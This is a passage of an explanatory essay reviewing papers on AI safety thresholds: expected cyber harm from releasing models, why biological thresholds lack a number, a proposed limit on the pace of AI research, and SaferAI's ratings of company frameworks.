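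| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage that makes an incident a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To get below that, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and the $67.9 billion is a yearly total that comes mostly from small crimes.

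Few of the inputs come from data. Two that do are the total baseline and the 60 percent success rate for attacks on large companies' networks. That rate is Mythos Preview's result on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, which was undefended, so it is probably too high for a real company. The paper also estimates the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the first figure.

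The paper uses its own assumptions for nearly everything else, including the number of attempts, the damage per success, the effect of AI on each kind of attack and every release multiplier. It also adjusts the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the match with the total is no evidence that the individual figures are right.

The $67.9 billion estimate could be too low or too high. The paper's general formula accounts for AI making existing attacks more successful as well as adding new ones, but the estimate includes only the new ones. If existing attackers succeeded as often as the new ones at the six most common kinds of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion. But the paper also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI helped them prevent three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

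The conclusion about public access could still hold despite errors of this size, because the true figure would have to be 68 times lower to fall below $1 billion. The conclusion about vetted customers is much more sensitive to error. Nobody has measured the multipliers for that row, and if they were a little over three times as high, the added harm would exceed $1 billion.

The total also depends little on advanced hacking skill. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the added harm is still $49.9 billion, because the paper assumes such a model helps with phishing and simple malware as much as Mythos Preview does. The added harm from every model is therefore far above the $1 billion limit, so the limit can't be used to decide where between them to set a cyber threshold.

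The paper proposes requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the simulated attack within a budget of 100 million tokens. This threshold doesn't come from the harm calculation, and the paper says it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. To guard against lucky results, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because with the type of interval the paper uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero.

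Even so, a common rule would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements.

### Why biology gets no number

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biological weapons but doesn't calculate a result. Researchers can count cyberattacks and the losses they cause, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people die. Experts can estimate these numbers but have no outcomes to check them against.

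As a hypothetical example, suppose experts can say only that there are between one attempt a decade and ten a year, that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 attempts succeed, and that a success kills between 1,000 and 10 million people. Expected deaths could then be anywhere from one a century to a million a year, a range that includes almost any limit a government might choose.

Estimating the effect of AI is also difficult because an attack has several stages, from planning through acquisition and production to delivery. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with an 80 percent chance of planning well and a 2 percent chance of getting through production has a 1.6 percent chance of doing both. A model that makes the planning perfect increases that combined chance to only 2 percent, whereas a model that raises the chance of getting through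 production to 20 percent increases it to 16 percent.

Existing tests mostly measure planning and laboratory knowledge. The paper found no test that covers the whole process, has been validated by several companies and isn't saturated by the best models. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write protocols come closest. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. But the samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

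The physical obstacles may not last either. Automated laboratories and biological design tools could take over work that now requires skilled hands. Attackers may also have more than one way to get through a stage. If three independent routes each work 10 percent of the time, someone who tries all three succeeds 27 percent of the time.

The paper therefore sets no number for a biological threshold, but it specifies the evidence one would need, which is that a model substantially improves people's chances at the hardest stages. Leaving out the number is the right decision, and gathering that evidence would be a better use of researchers' time than another knowledge quiz. Without a number, though, expected harm can't yet be used to judge whether companies' existing biological thresholds are too high or too low.

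### A common limit on the pace of AI research

Faster AI research could worsen many kinds of harm at once, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* doesn't use its harm formula there. Instead, it proposes a common threshold for the pace of progress, which a company or an outsider would check in three steps:

1. Measure progress with a broad index of capability, preferably the Epoch Capabilities Index.
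2. Calculate the normal yearly gain from a fixed earlier period, such as 2024. If the period kept moving forward, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline and might never show up.
3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier. The company has crossed the threshold if the rate of gain between them is at least five times the normal rate.

The paper applies this to Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the normal rate of 16.4. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16.

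The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which describes a period of several months in which AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The paper argues that three months at this pace are equivalent to Anthropic's doubling threshold, because both put the company a year ahead of the trend. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of progress, and a year at double the pace produces 24, so each adds 12 months to the usual amount.

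The two thresholds are still far apart in practice. A company that kept up four times the normal pace for years would never cross the common threshold. Anthropic says it has met its own, although METR put the company's acceleration at only 1.9. The paper's threshold is meant as a minimum that every company could accept, but it is so permissive that a company would probably cross it only when an emergency was already well under way. The scores are also lagging indicators, and a company could lower its measured pace by delaying a release.

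The common threshold has one advantage over Anthropic's in that nobody has to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused. The paper reasonably argues that very fast progress is a concern whatever its cause.

### How company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, rated twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

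The policies lack most of the numbers that a threshold based on harm would need. None states the probability at which the company would consider a given amount of harm unacceptable. xAI names an amount, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but no probability. Eight of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and none scores above 10 percent for quantitative standards that safeguards against misuse must meet.

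SaferAI wants each company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company should then pair each measurable capability threshold with a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, and use a risk model to explain why the pair keeps risk within the limit. If the company can't meet the standard, it should pause development until it can.

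These ratings cover what the policies contain, not what companies do, and a company could score well with a threshold that is much too high. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. SaferAI is not neutral about the method, since it developed the risk modelling that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses. It also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But anyone can check the most important finding, that no policy contains a probability of harm, and doing so requires little judgement.

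### Invented inputs and rare disasters

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Suppose experts know the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success only to within a factor of three. In the worst case, the product is wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they will probably cancel in part, but the product could still easily be six or seven times too high or too low. The cyber paper warns about this repeatedly but gives single values for most inputs and leaves the full calculation of uncertainty to later work.

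Publishing a range would be more honest, but someone would have to decide what happens when the limit falls inside it. One cautious rule would be to compare the limit with the upper end of the range. Developers would have a reason to pay for better evidence, because a narrower range could let them release more. For biology, the range is so wide that this rule might forbid almost every release.

Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. Expected harm of $50 million a year could come from 50 frauds of $1 million each, or from a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster. Many people would reasonably consider the risk of disaster worse, since a society can absorb ordinary fraud much more easily.

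Some regulators limit large accidents more strictly than their expected deaths alone would require. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, but only 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. A limit based only on expected deaths would allow the larger accident a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times as high.

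A limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is easy to write, but a developer could release models for decades without learning whether that chance was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

Better data wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept. Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Maritime regulators were more systematic. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit to society justifies the risk of one death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

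A limit also needs a clear scope. If each of six developers could add $1 billion of expected harm a year, together they could add $6 billion. US rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would have to choose between limits for each model, each company and the whole industry. Limits for each model are the easiest to enforce, but they let total risk grow when a company releases several models.

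Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these choices, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Although the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, it also says the final decision about acceptable risk requires public debate. So far, companies have mostly decided alone. In SaferAI's ratings, almost none earned any credit for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

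Critics can object that nobody will agree on a tolerable number of deaths. Defenders of risk thresholds reply that companies already choose how much harm to tolerate, without stating it. In the fraud example, a company that allows open access up to a 10 percent success rate accepts $50 million a year of added harm, whether or not it calculates that figure. Koessler and colleagues add that if the choice is hard, the discussion should start sooner.

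This reply deals well with the political objection but less well with the lack of evidence, because stating a guess openly doesn't make it accurate. Insisting on a shared estimate first could also delay safeguards that people would support despite disagreeing about the risk.

Expected-harm estimates are therefore most useful when the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off, as it would for public access to a model that is good at hacking. The conclusion for vetted access depends on a guess, but the calculation at least shows that an auditor should first measure how many criminals get through the vetting.
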